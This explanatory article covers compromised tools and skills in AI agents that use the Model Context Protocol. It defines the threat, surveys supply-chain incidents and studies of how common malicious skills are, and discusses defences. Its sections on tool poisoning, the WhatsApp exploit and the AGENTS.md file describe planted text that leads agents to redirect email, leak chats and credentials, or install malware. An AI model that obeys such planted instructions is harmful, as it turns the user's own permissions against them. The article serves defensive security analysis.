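# Compromised Tools in AI Agents: Malicious Code and Prompt Injection from One Source

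## How an agent uses tools and who supplies them

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results in a loop. A tool is a function that lets the agent read, analyse or change something outside the model, such as a calendar, a database or a mailbox. A model without tools can only suggest steps for a person to carry out, and *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands. An agent carries out the steps itself, often through software that the model's developer did not write. Each tool is a program that runs with whatever permissions somebody has given it, and it also supplies text that the model reads and may act on. An attacker who controls a tool can therefore do harm through its code or its text.

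### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find half an hour next week when she and her colleague Maya are both free, and to email Maya the time. The agent has one tool that searches calendars and another that sends email.

Most agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. In MCP, a tool server is a program that offers one or more tools to an agent. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat program or a coding assistant, and it keeps a separate connection to each tool server.

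Before the model chooses a tool, the host requests a list of available tools from each server. Each entry is a tool description, which consists of a name, a plain-language explanation, and an input format listing the arguments the tool accepts. For example, an email tool in the Model Context Protocol documentation takes a recipient, a subject and a body. The host puts the descriptions and the user's request into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output.

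The model then writes a short piece of structured text that names the calendar tool and fills in its arguments, here two people and a range of dates. The host passes this call to the calendar server, where a program, not the model, opens the calendar and returns a tool result, perhaps a list of three free slots. The host adds the list to the context, and the model uses the longer context to choose its next step. It picks Tuesday at ten and calls the email tool with Maya's address, a subject line and a message. The email program sends the message and returns a confirmation, which the host adds to the context. The model reads the confirmation and tells the user that the invitation has been sent.

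A person may or may not see a tool call before it happens. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. These recommendations are not binding, so an application can send Maya's email without asking her to confirm it. The protocol also doesn't prescribe how an application should ask.

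MCP keeps servers separate from one another. Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol architecture, a server should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. The email server receives an address, a subject and a body, but no information from the calendar search except what the model copies into the message. The model, however, receives descriptions and results from both servers together in one context.

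### The call in notation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the data and tools that agents take in while they run, write a tool call like this:

$$\mathrm{Invoke}(T, \theta, \mathcal{C}) \to (o, \Delta)$$

In the email step, $T$ is the tool that sends messages. The arguments $\theta$ are Maya's address, the subject line and the text. $\mathcal{C}$ is the execution context, the credentials and resources available to the call, such as the access token for the user's mail account and any files the program can open on the machine where it runs. It is separate from the model's context, so a token can be in $\mathcal{C}$ without the model ever reading it. The output $o$ is the confirmation. The side effects $\Delta$ are the changes the call makes, here a new message in Maya's inbox and a copy in the sent folder. For the calendar search, $o$ is the list of free slots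 and $\Delta$ should be empty, except perhaps for a log entry.

The model picks $T$ and $\theta$. Whoever set up the server settled most of $\mathcal{C}$, possibly months earlier. The tool's program produces $o$ and $\Delta$, but only $o$ goes back to the model. If the email program also sent a copy to a stranger, the model would have no sign of it unless it appeared in the output.

A tool can do harm in two ways, which correspond roughly to the split between its output $o$ and its side effects $\Delta$. In the text route, the agent does the harm after reading the tool's description or results. The output contributes to this route because it joins the context and so affects the agent's next choice of tool and arguments. In the code route, the tool's own program does the harm through its side effects when someone installs, starts or calls it.

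The formula describes a single call, so it doesn't capture what happens earlier. A tool description enters the context before any call, and a program can act during installation or at startup. A harmful side effect can come from text the model reads as well as from malicious code. If text in a calendar entry leads the agent to email the user's diary to an outsider, the harm appears in the email program's $\Delta$, even though the program worked as its author intended. Yang and colleagues count such cases as attacks on the arguments, because $T$ and the credentials are genuine and the attacker has influenced $\theta$.

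### Who writes, hosts, lists and updates tools

Anyone can write a tool server, and MCP's designers wanted servers to be easy to build. By mid-2026, operators had reportedly put more than 10,000 servers into production. Some come from the companies whose services they connect to. Zoom, for example, has built servers that bring information from its meetings into AI applications, according to a statement in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. Others are open-source projects or private servers that a company runs for its own staff.

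A server can be local or remote. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, local servers typically serve a single client and remote servers serve many, but who controls the running program matters more for security. A local server runs on the user's own machine and changes when a person or an automatic process installs a new version. A remote server runs on its operator's computers, and the operator can replace the program at any time without any visible change on the user's machine.

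Users and applications find servers through catalogues. The MCP project opened an official one, the MCP Registry, as a preview in September 2025. The launch post describes its contents as "self-reported information" from the servers' maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The registry holds no code. Each entry gives a server's name and description and points either to a package on a public repository, such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python), or to the address of a remote server. According to the Model Context Protocol registry documentation, the registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. It leaves code scanning to the package repositories and to the marketplaces that draw on its entries, though its maintainers can remove a malicious entry by hand. A listing is therefore decent evidence of which account published a server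 but very little evidence of how the server behaves.

Publishers update an entry in the Model Context Protocol registry by submitting a new version, and each published version's metadata is permanent, according to the registry's FAQ. But if an entry points to a remote server, the program running there can change without any change to the entry.

Tool descriptions can also change. In the November 2025 specification from Model Context Protocol (2025), a server notifies the client that its list of tools has changed, the client requests the list again, and the server returns the updated tools. The July 2026 revision still allows these changes and adds an expiry time to each list so that clients know how long they may reuse a stored copy, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

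Agents also load skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, for particular kinds of task. The meeting agent might have one that contains a company's rules for scheduling. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how a skill loads in stages. When the agent starts, only the name and description of each installed skill enter its context. If a skill seems relevant to the task, the model reads the main instruction file and then opens other files in the folder as needed. The agent can run a script without loading its text into the context, as in Anthropic's example of a PDF skill with a script that extracts the fields of a form. A skill can therefore add instructions to the model's context and also supply code that the model runs without reading.

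Anthropic published the skill format as an open standard on 18 December 2025, and within two days Willison (2025) reported that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for Codex, its coding agent. Writing a skill takes no programming. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* lists product managers and analysts among those who already write them, and notes that they can store the files in Google Drive or Git and share them with a team. Public marketplaces also distribute skills. ClawHub's *agentskills-io* page, for example, shows a one-line install command and an audit label that reads "Pass". Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may introduce vulnerabilities or direct its model, Claude, to send data out, and recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others before use.

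### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. It is possible because language models receive instructions and information in the same form. The user's request, the tool descriptions and the calendar results are all text in one context, and nothing about this format forces the model to treat one passage as a command and another as content.

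In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious text into the model's input. A visitor to a company's booking assistant might do this to override the company's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text somewhere an agent will read it while working for someone else, such as a web page, document or email. A stranger could send the user a meeting invitation with notes meant for her agent, and the calendar tool would return those notes along with the time and place. Yang and colleagues explain that indirect injection depends on the agent's use of tools, because a browser or email connection brings the untrusted content into the context. The victim is usually the user, who typed nothing unusual and may never see the text.

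### Supply-chain attacks before agents

A software supply-chain attack, which does not require a language model, reaches victims through software they already trust. The attacker tampers with a component that other software needs to run, or with the process that builds and delivers that component. Such components are called dependencies, including those that a program's other dependencies need.

The JavaScript package event-stream averaged about two million downloads a week in 2018, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues. That September, a new maintainer who had gained control of the project by deception added a dependency that later carried malicious code. The code targeted only the Bitcoin wallet Copay and was designed to collect the private keys of accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm's *Details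 about the event-stream incident* records that its security team received a report on 26 November and removed the package, after Copay had released several versions containing the code.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools present in many Linux systems. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) traces how an attacker joined the project in October 2021, did useful work for more than two years, became a maintainer, and planted a backdoor in early 2024. The backdoor would have let the holder of a particular key into servers running OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logins were using too much processor time. He disclosed the backdoor on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), before most Linux distributions had adopted the two affected versions.

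OpenSSH does not use the XZ library directly, but several Linux distributions modify it to work with another component that does depend on XZ. An administrator could have examined OpenSSH's own source code carefully and found nothing wrong. Copay's users were in a similar position, since few of them had probably heard of event-stream, let alone the package it depended on.

The way software is delivered also affects what a careful user can examine. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) summarises a government meeting on supply-chain security, where participants observed that buyers of proprietary software must trust the vendor, whereas trust in open-source software rests on the source code and the process that delivered it. A remote tool server requires the same trust in the vendor as proprietary software, even when its source code is public, because the user cannot see which program is running.

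### Dependencies fixed before release and tools chosen at run time

Copay's developers assembled their wallet, event-stream included, and then shipped the finished build to their users. An investigator could take that build and list what was in it. Yang and colleagues argue that agents remove this fixed object. Conventional software declares its dependencies, and developers can resolve and verify them before deployment, while an agent puts together part of what it depends on as it works. Their account divides the supply of a tool into discovery, implementation and invocation:

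$$f_{\text{resolve}}(\text{Intent}) \to \text{Tool ID}, \qquad \text{Load}(\text{Tool ID}) \to \text{Runtime Code}, \qquad \text{Invoke}(T, \theta, \mathcal{C}) \to (o, \Delta)$$

In a conventional program, the developer normally chooses each component and fixes its code before release, leaving only its invocation to run time. With an agent, the choice, the code and the invocation can all be determined after the user has typed a request. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent booking a flight to a conference in Berlin and a nearby hotel. It searches the web, finds a blog advertising a corporate discount through an outside service, then downloads and runs a Python library recommended there. Nobody had vetted the blog or the library when the agent went into use. On this view, the blog is as much a dependency as the library, because the agent acted on it. Dependencies can also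 be circular, since one agent may later read what another has written.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Much ordinary software automatically picks up new versions of its dependencies, and the event-stream attacker's dependency arrived in such a version. Many agents choose only among tools that a person connected in advance. The meeting agent, for example, downloads nothing. It has two servers, and only the tools the model calls, the arguments it passes and the results it gets back vary from one run to the next. The travel agent is at the opposite extreme, and coding agents are often close to it because they routinely install packages.

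Even for the meeting agent, though, a check before release covers less than it would for a wallet application. A reviewer who lists the two servers and reads every tool description on Monday cannot read the invitations that the calendar tool will return on Friday. If the email server is remote, the reviewer also cannot know whether it will still be running the same program by then.

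## What counts as a compromised tool

A tool is compromised if an attacker controls its code, description or results, whether from its first release or after a later change. Skills count as tools here because they can also supply both text and code.

Whether a tool counts as compromised depends on whether an attacker controls it, not on how it behaves. An attacker can control a tool for weeks before using it, and during that time all of its code and text may be harmless. A tool can also do serious damage with no attacker involved, because its author made a mistake or the model passed it the wrong arguments. Researchers who count malicious tools can't observe control directly, so they work from behaviour. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a skill malicious if it does something like stealing credentials and its implementation points to intentional abuse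 rather than a bug. This rule leaves out skills that an attacker controls but has not yet used.

### Cases near the boundary

Suppose the agent that arranges the meeting with Maya also has a tool that fetches web pages, and it fetches a restaurant's page where someone has planted instructions for agents. The tool is not compromised, because it accurately returned the page the agent asked for. The definition is harder to apply here because the attacker did write part of a result. But the attacker's influence stops at that page, whereas someone who controlled the tool could alter every result, including pages from the company's own website. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a security analysis of MCP, also lists controlling a server and injecting content into the sources that servers read as separate attacker capabilities. The planted words enter the model's context either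 way, but replacing the tool removes the attacker only if the tool is compromised. Any sound replacement for the web tool would return the same poisoned page.

A tool with a security bug, including one inherited from shared software, does not count as compromised until an attacker uses the bug to take control. Maloyan and Namiot mention a database server with an SQL injection flaw, which lets crafted input run as database commands. The maintainer can fix such a flaw, and users should install the fix quickly. With a compromised tool, the attacker may be issuing the updates, and the newest version may be the harmful one. A defender therefore needs to know which problem she has before deciding whether to update or go back to an older version.

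A lookalike, which an attacker publishes under a name close to a trusted tool's, counts as compromised from its first release, even if it starts as an exact working copy of the original. The original remains sound, and its publisher can't repair the lookalike. A check on the publisher's identity may well pass, because the attacker owns the account behind the lookalike. Honest developers also copy open-source code and choose similar names, and this alone doesn't make their tools compromised.

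A tool that turns harmful in an update is compromised from the moment the attacker gains control. For event-stream, that was when the new maintainer took over, before any malicious code appeared. The moment is harder to date when the original author turns against the users, because control doesn't change hands and outsiders can't tell when the author's intentions changed. The first harmful version is a more useful marker for defenders because it separates users who need to replace their passwords and keys from those who only need to stop updating.

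A remote service that changes behind the same interface is compromised by the same standard, but there may be no version number to mark the change. The security company ESET describes a skill called CreditClawAI, which gives an agent a credit card with a spending allowance. Its author could change the skill's behaviour at any time and redirect the purchases. Another skill promises to score the quality of videos and needs the user's API key, a secret code that gives access to a paid service. A later change could send that key to somebody else. ESET describes these as risks and reports no thefts, so on this evidence neither skill is compromised. If the ability to change a service were enough, every remote tool would count. An investigator can compare two versions of a downloaded package, but she needs logs to learn what a remote service did before she examined it.

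The last case comes from a customer's machine. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents read a file of that name when they start work in a folder and treat its contents as instructions. This one made the agent rewrite its own configuration and try to install a known malicious npm package. Forever Security, whose product was running on the machine, stopped the agent before any code ran. The company then reproduced the attack in tests on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The company says in its headline that such files arrive from the web, and its tests showed that a website can put one in the folder. But it could not determine how the customer's file got there, as David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*.

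An instruction file like this is not a tool, because the agent never calls it. It is closer to the poisoned web page. But an agent's configuration usually lists its tool servers, so a planted file could make the agent register a server that the attacker runs. That server would be a compromised tool from the start, although no person had chosen it. The defender would have to remove both. Deleting only the file would leave the server connected, and disconnecting only the server would leave the file, which could get the server registered again the next time the agent starts in that folder.

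### Three stages of entry

A tool can be compromised at any of the three stages Yang and colleagues distinguish: when it is chosen, when its code is loaded, or when the agent calls it.

An attacker can get a harmful tool chosen without breaking into anything. A name similar to another tool's, an advertisement, a high install count or an attractive description may be enough. These can mislead either the person who installs tools or the model that selects among them. In the meeting example, the user might install the wrong email server, or the model might choose the wrong one of two email tools already connected.

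At the loading stage, the code can be compromised even if the choice of tool was correct. The attacker may have taken over the publisher's account, altered a dependency or released a harmful update. Loading covers installation, later updates and each start of the program. For a skill, it also includes the model reading the instruction file, so harmful text can enter before the agent has called anything.

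A remote service that has passed every earlier check can still misbehave on a particular request when the agent calls it. The restaurant page also enters at this stage, through a sound tool, so harmful text in a result doesn't prove that the tool is compromised. The investigator still has to find out who wrote the text and whether the tool returned it accurately.

### The OWASP and MITRE categories

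OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is one of two organisations that publish lists security teams use to label such attacks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduces the foundation's list of ten risks for agents and gives an example for most of them. The category closest to a compromised tool is ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, which concerns components that attackers poison while an agent system is running. It overlaps with ASI01 (hijacking of an agent's goal), ASI02 (misuse of legitimate tools) and ASI05 (unexpected code execution).

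A single attack can fall under all four categories. If a compromised email server returns text that redirects the agent, both ASI04 and ASI01 apply. ASI02 also applies if the agent then deletes entries with an uncompromised calendar tool, and ASI05 applies if it runs a program the attacker supplied. The labels are useful for finding controls, but adding up incidents by category would count some of them several times.

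Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate ASI04 with the GitHub MCP exploit, which the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025. The misleading text was in a public discussion thread on GitHub, and the agent read it through GitHub's own server, which worked as intended. Under the definition used here, this is another poisoned page rather than a compromised tool, so ASI04 is the broader category.

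MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its entry *AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0010.005) covers supply chain attacks through agent tools, which can be published packages or remote services and can contain malicious code or injected prompts. The entry cites the firm Koi Security for a case in which attackers took private user data through a poisoned MCP server. A separate entry, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110), covers the poisoning of benign tools already in the agent's environment. It classes this technique as persistence, meaning a way for an attacker to keep access.

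The two MITRE entries differ mainly in when the tool reaches the victim. AML.T0010.005 covers a lookalike that a user installs today, while AML.T0110 covers a change to an email tool that the user has had for months. The same harmful update can fall under the first entry for new users and the second for existing ones. Together, the entries are closer than ASI04 to the definition used here because they cover both code and text, in first releases and later changes. ATLAS also has a separate technique for prompt injection, which would cover an attack that arrives through an uncompromised web tool.

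### An email server, a demonstration and a family of cloned skills

Koi Security reported a poisoned server of this kind in September 2025. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their applications. A developer with no connection to Postmark had published postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the service. Fifteen versions worked as users expected, but the next one, 1.0.16, also sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Sending would have looked normal to the agent and its user.

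The publisher removed the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not affect copies already installed. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use to estimate that 300 organisations were affected, and guessed how much email each one sent. The package was plainly harmful, and its hidden copying was not part of any test, but the figure of 300 is based on an assumption about downloads rather than a count of known victims.

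The case also falls under two headings. The package was a kind of lookalike, since users could easily have mistaken it for Postmark's own, and the harm arrived in an update. The same person published every version, so comparing the publishers of 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have shown no change.

In a June 2026 demonstration, the security firm AIR built a fake skill, placed it in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent agents to an outside page that AIR could rewrite after a scanner had approved the skill. Every scanner the firm tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR then changed the page, and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR designed the payload to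 be harmless, and the skill collected only the user's email address.

AIR had the kind of control an attacker would need, so the skill is a fair test of the definition, but nobody has reported a theft. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) followed the traces on GitHub, including the request to add the skill, the review of that request and the file itself. He separates what he could verify from what rests on AIR's word, and notes that the firm sells security products. The count of 26,000 is AIR's own. Even if it is exact, it measures the reach of one promoted skill and does not show how often criminals do the same.

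Criminals used a similar delay that summer. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the company Vercel. On 2 July 2026 the attacker set up a lookalike of the organisation behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the tool's entire source code. The cloned skills were on the registry by 5 July, with files still identical to the originals. Malicious code appeared in the surrounding repository the next day. On 11 July the attacker changed the skills themselves, adding setup instructions that led agents to download and run a program that steals credentials.

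The campaign entered at all three stages. The attacker influenced the choice with a familiar name and a growing install count. Some harmful code ran when an agent followed the setup instructions or, in a later version, when the package manager installed the software. Other code ran only when someone used certain functions of the installed program. The credential-stealing code searched more than 100 places for passwords, access tokens, and keys to cloud accounts and remote servers. When Zenity ran the skills in a controlled environment, it observed credentials being collected.

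When Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August, the registry had counted more than 1.7 million installs of the family. Vercel and Microsoft's GitHub removed the listings and repositories on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The same attacker had also put two packages on PyPI. Defenders identified one in less than two hours and the other within an hour, while the harmful skills stayed up for about three weeks. This is only one attacker's experience, but it suggests that PyPI, the older repository, had much faster detection around it.

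The 1.7 million figure adds up installs across a family of skills that refer to one another, so it may count the same user several times. It also includes some installs made when the skill files were clean, and an installed skill causes harm only once one of its triggers runs. Zenity says it does not know the number of unique victims. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* repeats that caution and adds that anyone who installed one of the skills has to remove it by hand, since copies can survive on users' machines and in other repositories. It also notes that Zenity sells agent security.

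### How common malicious skills are

Liu and colleagues published the first large study of malicious skills in February 2026. In January, they collected 98,380 skills from two registries that index public GitHub repositories. They searched the code and instructions for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, and 762 triggered at least one warning sign. Two reviewers confirmed 157 of these as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

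The researchers call their count a lower bound, and their own checks show how far it may fall below the true total. They reviewed 413 of the candidates that the test had not confirmed and judged 1.9% of them to be missed attacks. If the same share held across all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 78 more malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the reviewed candidates contained triggers that did not fire within the time limit, so the test couldn't determine what those skills would do. The researchers never ran the remaining 94,093 skills, which matched no pattern.

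*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, June 2026) examined a larger collection of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. The detector used a small language model to find the passages most likely to act as instructions, then passed the top five to a stronger model to judge. The study looked mainly for harmful instructions and largely excluded malicious code. Two reviewers read 359 flagged skills and found 131 malicious, 80 that were offensive security tools or had both harmful and legitimate uses, and 27 false alarms. The other 121 remained in dispute.

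The confirmed cases make up about 0.10% of the collection. If every disputed case were malicious, the share would rise to 0.19%. The detector was also set to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing attacks. In a laboratory test with nearly the same settings, it found 11 of 21 malicious skills. The true number in these marketplaces was therefore probably higher, but a laboratory test on so few skills is a poor basis for estimating how much higher.

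VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, reported a far higher share. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills that the service had received and classes 6,637 of them as malicious. VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of those 6,637, because the harmful part was plain-language instructions. A definition limited to code would have excluded more than 4,000 of the malicious skills.

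Results from two security companies fall between these extremes. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills from major marketplaces. ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classed more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

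| Source | Where the skills came from | Number examined | Number judged malicious | Approximate share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues | Two registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Three marketplaces, 2026 | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Major marketplaces, early 2026 | 3,984 | 76 payloads | 1.9% |
| ESET, reported by Expert Insights | ESET's analysis, first half of 2026 | 900,000 | More than 3,000 | 0.3% |
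| VirusTotal | Skills submitted for checking | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% |

The highest share is nearly 200 times the lowest, probably in large part because the groups collected their skills differently. Liu and colleagues and Etteib and colleagues tried to collect whole catalogues. VirusTotal analysed skills that people and security systems submitted, which may include an unusually large share of suspicious files. Its 18.5% is a share of those submissions and doesn't measure how common malicious skills are in a marketplace.

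The share of malicious tools also depends on when they were collected. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites the security company Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills it analysed for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, carried malicious payloads. Those skills came from the first few weeks after OpenClaw's release. Etteib and colleagues later confirmed only 48 malicious skills among 30,228 on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, or about 0.16%. Removals and the growth of the marketplace could both have lowered the rate. But the later study used a detector that largely ignored malicious code, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much safer the marketplace had become.

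The groups also applied different standards. ESET put about 25,000 skills in a separate "suspicious" class, and including them would raise its rate roughly ninefold. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of their skills, but a critical issue can be an honest mistake. Liu and colleagues required harmful behaviour in a test, while Etteib and colleagues relied on reviewers reading the files. What they counted also varied. In an earlier scan of more than 60,000 skills, ESET said that 28% were updates of existing skills, so one skill could appear more than once.

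A single busy attacker can substantially change the measured rate of malicious skills. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and without that actor their rate would have been about 0.07%. Totals without a denominator are even harder to interpret. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported one such total in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. The total is good evidence that the attacks continued, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular skill is malicious.

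Each study counts an obscure skill and a popular one equally, so these percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing something harmful. Etteib and colleagues confirmed no malicious skills among the 2,512 they collected from skills.sh. In July, the small Paperclip family rose into that registry's list of trending skills. A few malicious entries would barely change the prevalence rate of a large catalogue, but they can reach many machines if they are popular.

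The studies also leave tool servers largely unmeasured. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude MCP servers, and the other collections in the table contain only skills. The closest evidence for servers comes from Maloyan and Namiot, who surveyed 127 installation guides and sorted the ways a malicious server could reach users into four groups. They attribute 34% to lookalike names, 28% to compromised dependencies, 23% to tutorials and documentation that point to malicious repositories, and 15% to poisoned marketplaces. Compromised dependencies enter when the code loads, while the other three mostly affect which tool a person chooses.

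Maloyan and Namiot introduce the survey without explaining how they selected the guides or assigned them to the groups, so these percentages can't be read as shares of real attacks. Their more concrete finding is that 73% of the guides tell readers to run a server directly from a GitHub address without checking whether anyone has altered the code. The server may well be sound, but if an attacker has changed the code at that address, nothing in these guides would help the reader notice.

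## How a tool's text can steer the model

A tool's description enters the model's context even if the model never uses the tool, and its results enter after each call. Anyone who installs a server from an unchecked address therefore lets a stranger write into that context before the agent has done any work. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of poisoned descriptions, notes that a poisoned description acts while the model is still deciding what to do, whereas a poisoned result acts after a call has run.

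Tool descriptions stay in the context across steps, so they can influence every choice the agent makes. A tool's result reaches only an agent that has called the tool, but the server writes it after seeing the arguments and can tailor it to the request. Skills load in stages, so their text enters the context both before and after the agent chooses to use them.

The host usually does little to check this text. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the MCP specification doesn't require applications to validate the descriptions that servers send. Five of the seven applications tested didn't validate them. The manipulation happens on the user's side, when the model reads the description, though the tool's program may run on a distant server.

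### A tool that the agent never called

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in tool descriptions. It pointed out that the model reads the whole description while the user typically sees a simplified version. In one of the firm's tests, which resembles the meeting example, researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a trusted email server and to a second server that offered a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description made false claims about how email worked on that system. When the user asked the agent to email one person, it sent the email to the attacker's address instead, and the change was visible only in the arguments of the call.

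Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed the same weakness with private messages. The agent had access to a WhatsApp server that worked as intended and to a server the researchers controlled, whose only tool supplied a fact of the day. The fact tool had a harmless description when the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a different one, and the application didn't ask for approval again. The agent then sent the user's next WhatsApp message to the researchers' number, along with the chat history in its context, without ever having called the fact tool.

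The description could do this because the model reads every description when it chooses a tool, and nothing stops one tool's description from affecting how the model uses another. MCP kept the servers separate throughout, and the fact server never saw a message. The model connected the two servers when it read a description from one and chats from the other, then wrote the arguments for WhatsApp's sending tool. WhatsApp's encryption protected the message in transit but could not stop it from going to the wrong person. Isolating the fact server's program would not have helped either, because the program did nothing harmful. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed a raw phone number and only part of the text.

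In a second experiment, Invariant Labs removed the malicious server and attacked by sending the user a WhatsApp message. The agent read the message when it listed recent chats, then leaked the user's contacts. The WhatsApp tool had not been compromised, but a compromised tool could put similar text into any result it returned. The researchers found this attack slightly harder than the one through a description. They speculated that training may lead models to give tool results less authority than descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context. They reported no success rates, so the experiments show that the attacks were possible but not how reliable they were.

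Another security firm, Trail of Bits, reached a similar result that month. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) explains how a tool's description alone could make the model forward a user's conversation to an attacker. The description could also take effect only when a chosen phrase or a particular kind of data appeared, so a short trial of the tool might not reveal the attack.

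### Why the weakness is hard to remove

These demonstrations used software from early 2025. The case for a more lasting weakness has four premises:

1. An agent needs the results of its tools to continue its task.
2. The results reach the model in the same stream of text as its instructions.
3. The model learns to tell the two apart in training, and nothing outside it enforces the distinction.
4. The model's choices carry the agent's authority.

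If all four hold, whoever writes a tool's results has some chance of directing what the agent does with its permissions. The same applies to tool descriptions, which the agent needs in order to choose a tool.

An agent doesn't always need a tool's results as free text. A calendar tool could return only start and end times, and the host could reject anything else, so the results couldn't include a sentence addressed to the model. Fixed formats like this work well for times, prices and yes-or-no answers. They are much less useful for summarising a mailbox or reading a web page, because the user wants the free text. Some designs instead keep tool results away from the model that plans the task. Neither approach removes the risk from tool descriptions, which normally have to explain in plain language what a tool is for.

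Hosts mark which parts of the model's input come from the developer, the user or a tool. These role markers give the model evidence about who wrote a passage, but applications differ in how carefully they keep the roles apart. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports that the chat program Claude Desktop strongly separates user instructions from tool outputs, while Langflow, a visual builder for AI workflows, often enforces no separation.

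However, a role marker labels text without limiting its effect on the model. A programmer can pass a customer's name to a database as a parameter, which the database will never run as a command. A language model has no equivalent, since the same computation processes the label and the words it labels. Tool descriptions are even harder to make safe, because the model must follow at least some of their instructions to use the tools correctly.

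Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, typically with the developer's above the user's and both above anything in a tool result. This training lowers the chance that a model will obey a planted instruction, and it has improved considerably since 2025, as the newer test figures below show. When a model does obey one, though, the host receives an ordinary tool call, and nothing in the call's form shows that an outsider caused it.

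Narrow permissions are the most reliable of these defences because they don't depend on the model's judgement. If the meeting agent can email only people in the user's company, it can't send her diary to a stranger, whatever it has read. But permissions don't prevent the agent from misusing an ability it needs. For example, the permission that lets it email Maya also lets it email the wrong colleague.

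Security specialists have an older term, "confused deputy", for a trusted program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of a company's purchasing agent. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every step.

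Fixed formats and narrow permissions can block the attack completely for some tasks, so the argument doesn't prove that every agent is vulnerable. When an agent must read free text and has broad permissions, whether an attack succeeds still depends on how often the model makes a mistake.

### False instructions and false facts

A compromised tool can also do harm without giving the model any instruction. For example, the calendar tool might falsely report that Maya is free only on Tuesday at ten. The agent then books that time, as the user asked, and Maya misses a meeting. Under the usual definition this isn't prompt injection, because the model followed only the user's instructions, even though it acted on false information.

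A false instruction can make an agent take an action unrelated to its task, such as copying a diary to an outsider. A false fact mostly changes an action the agent was already going to take, which can be just as harmful. If an agent pays invoices and a tool supplies the wrong account number, the money goes to the wrong account.

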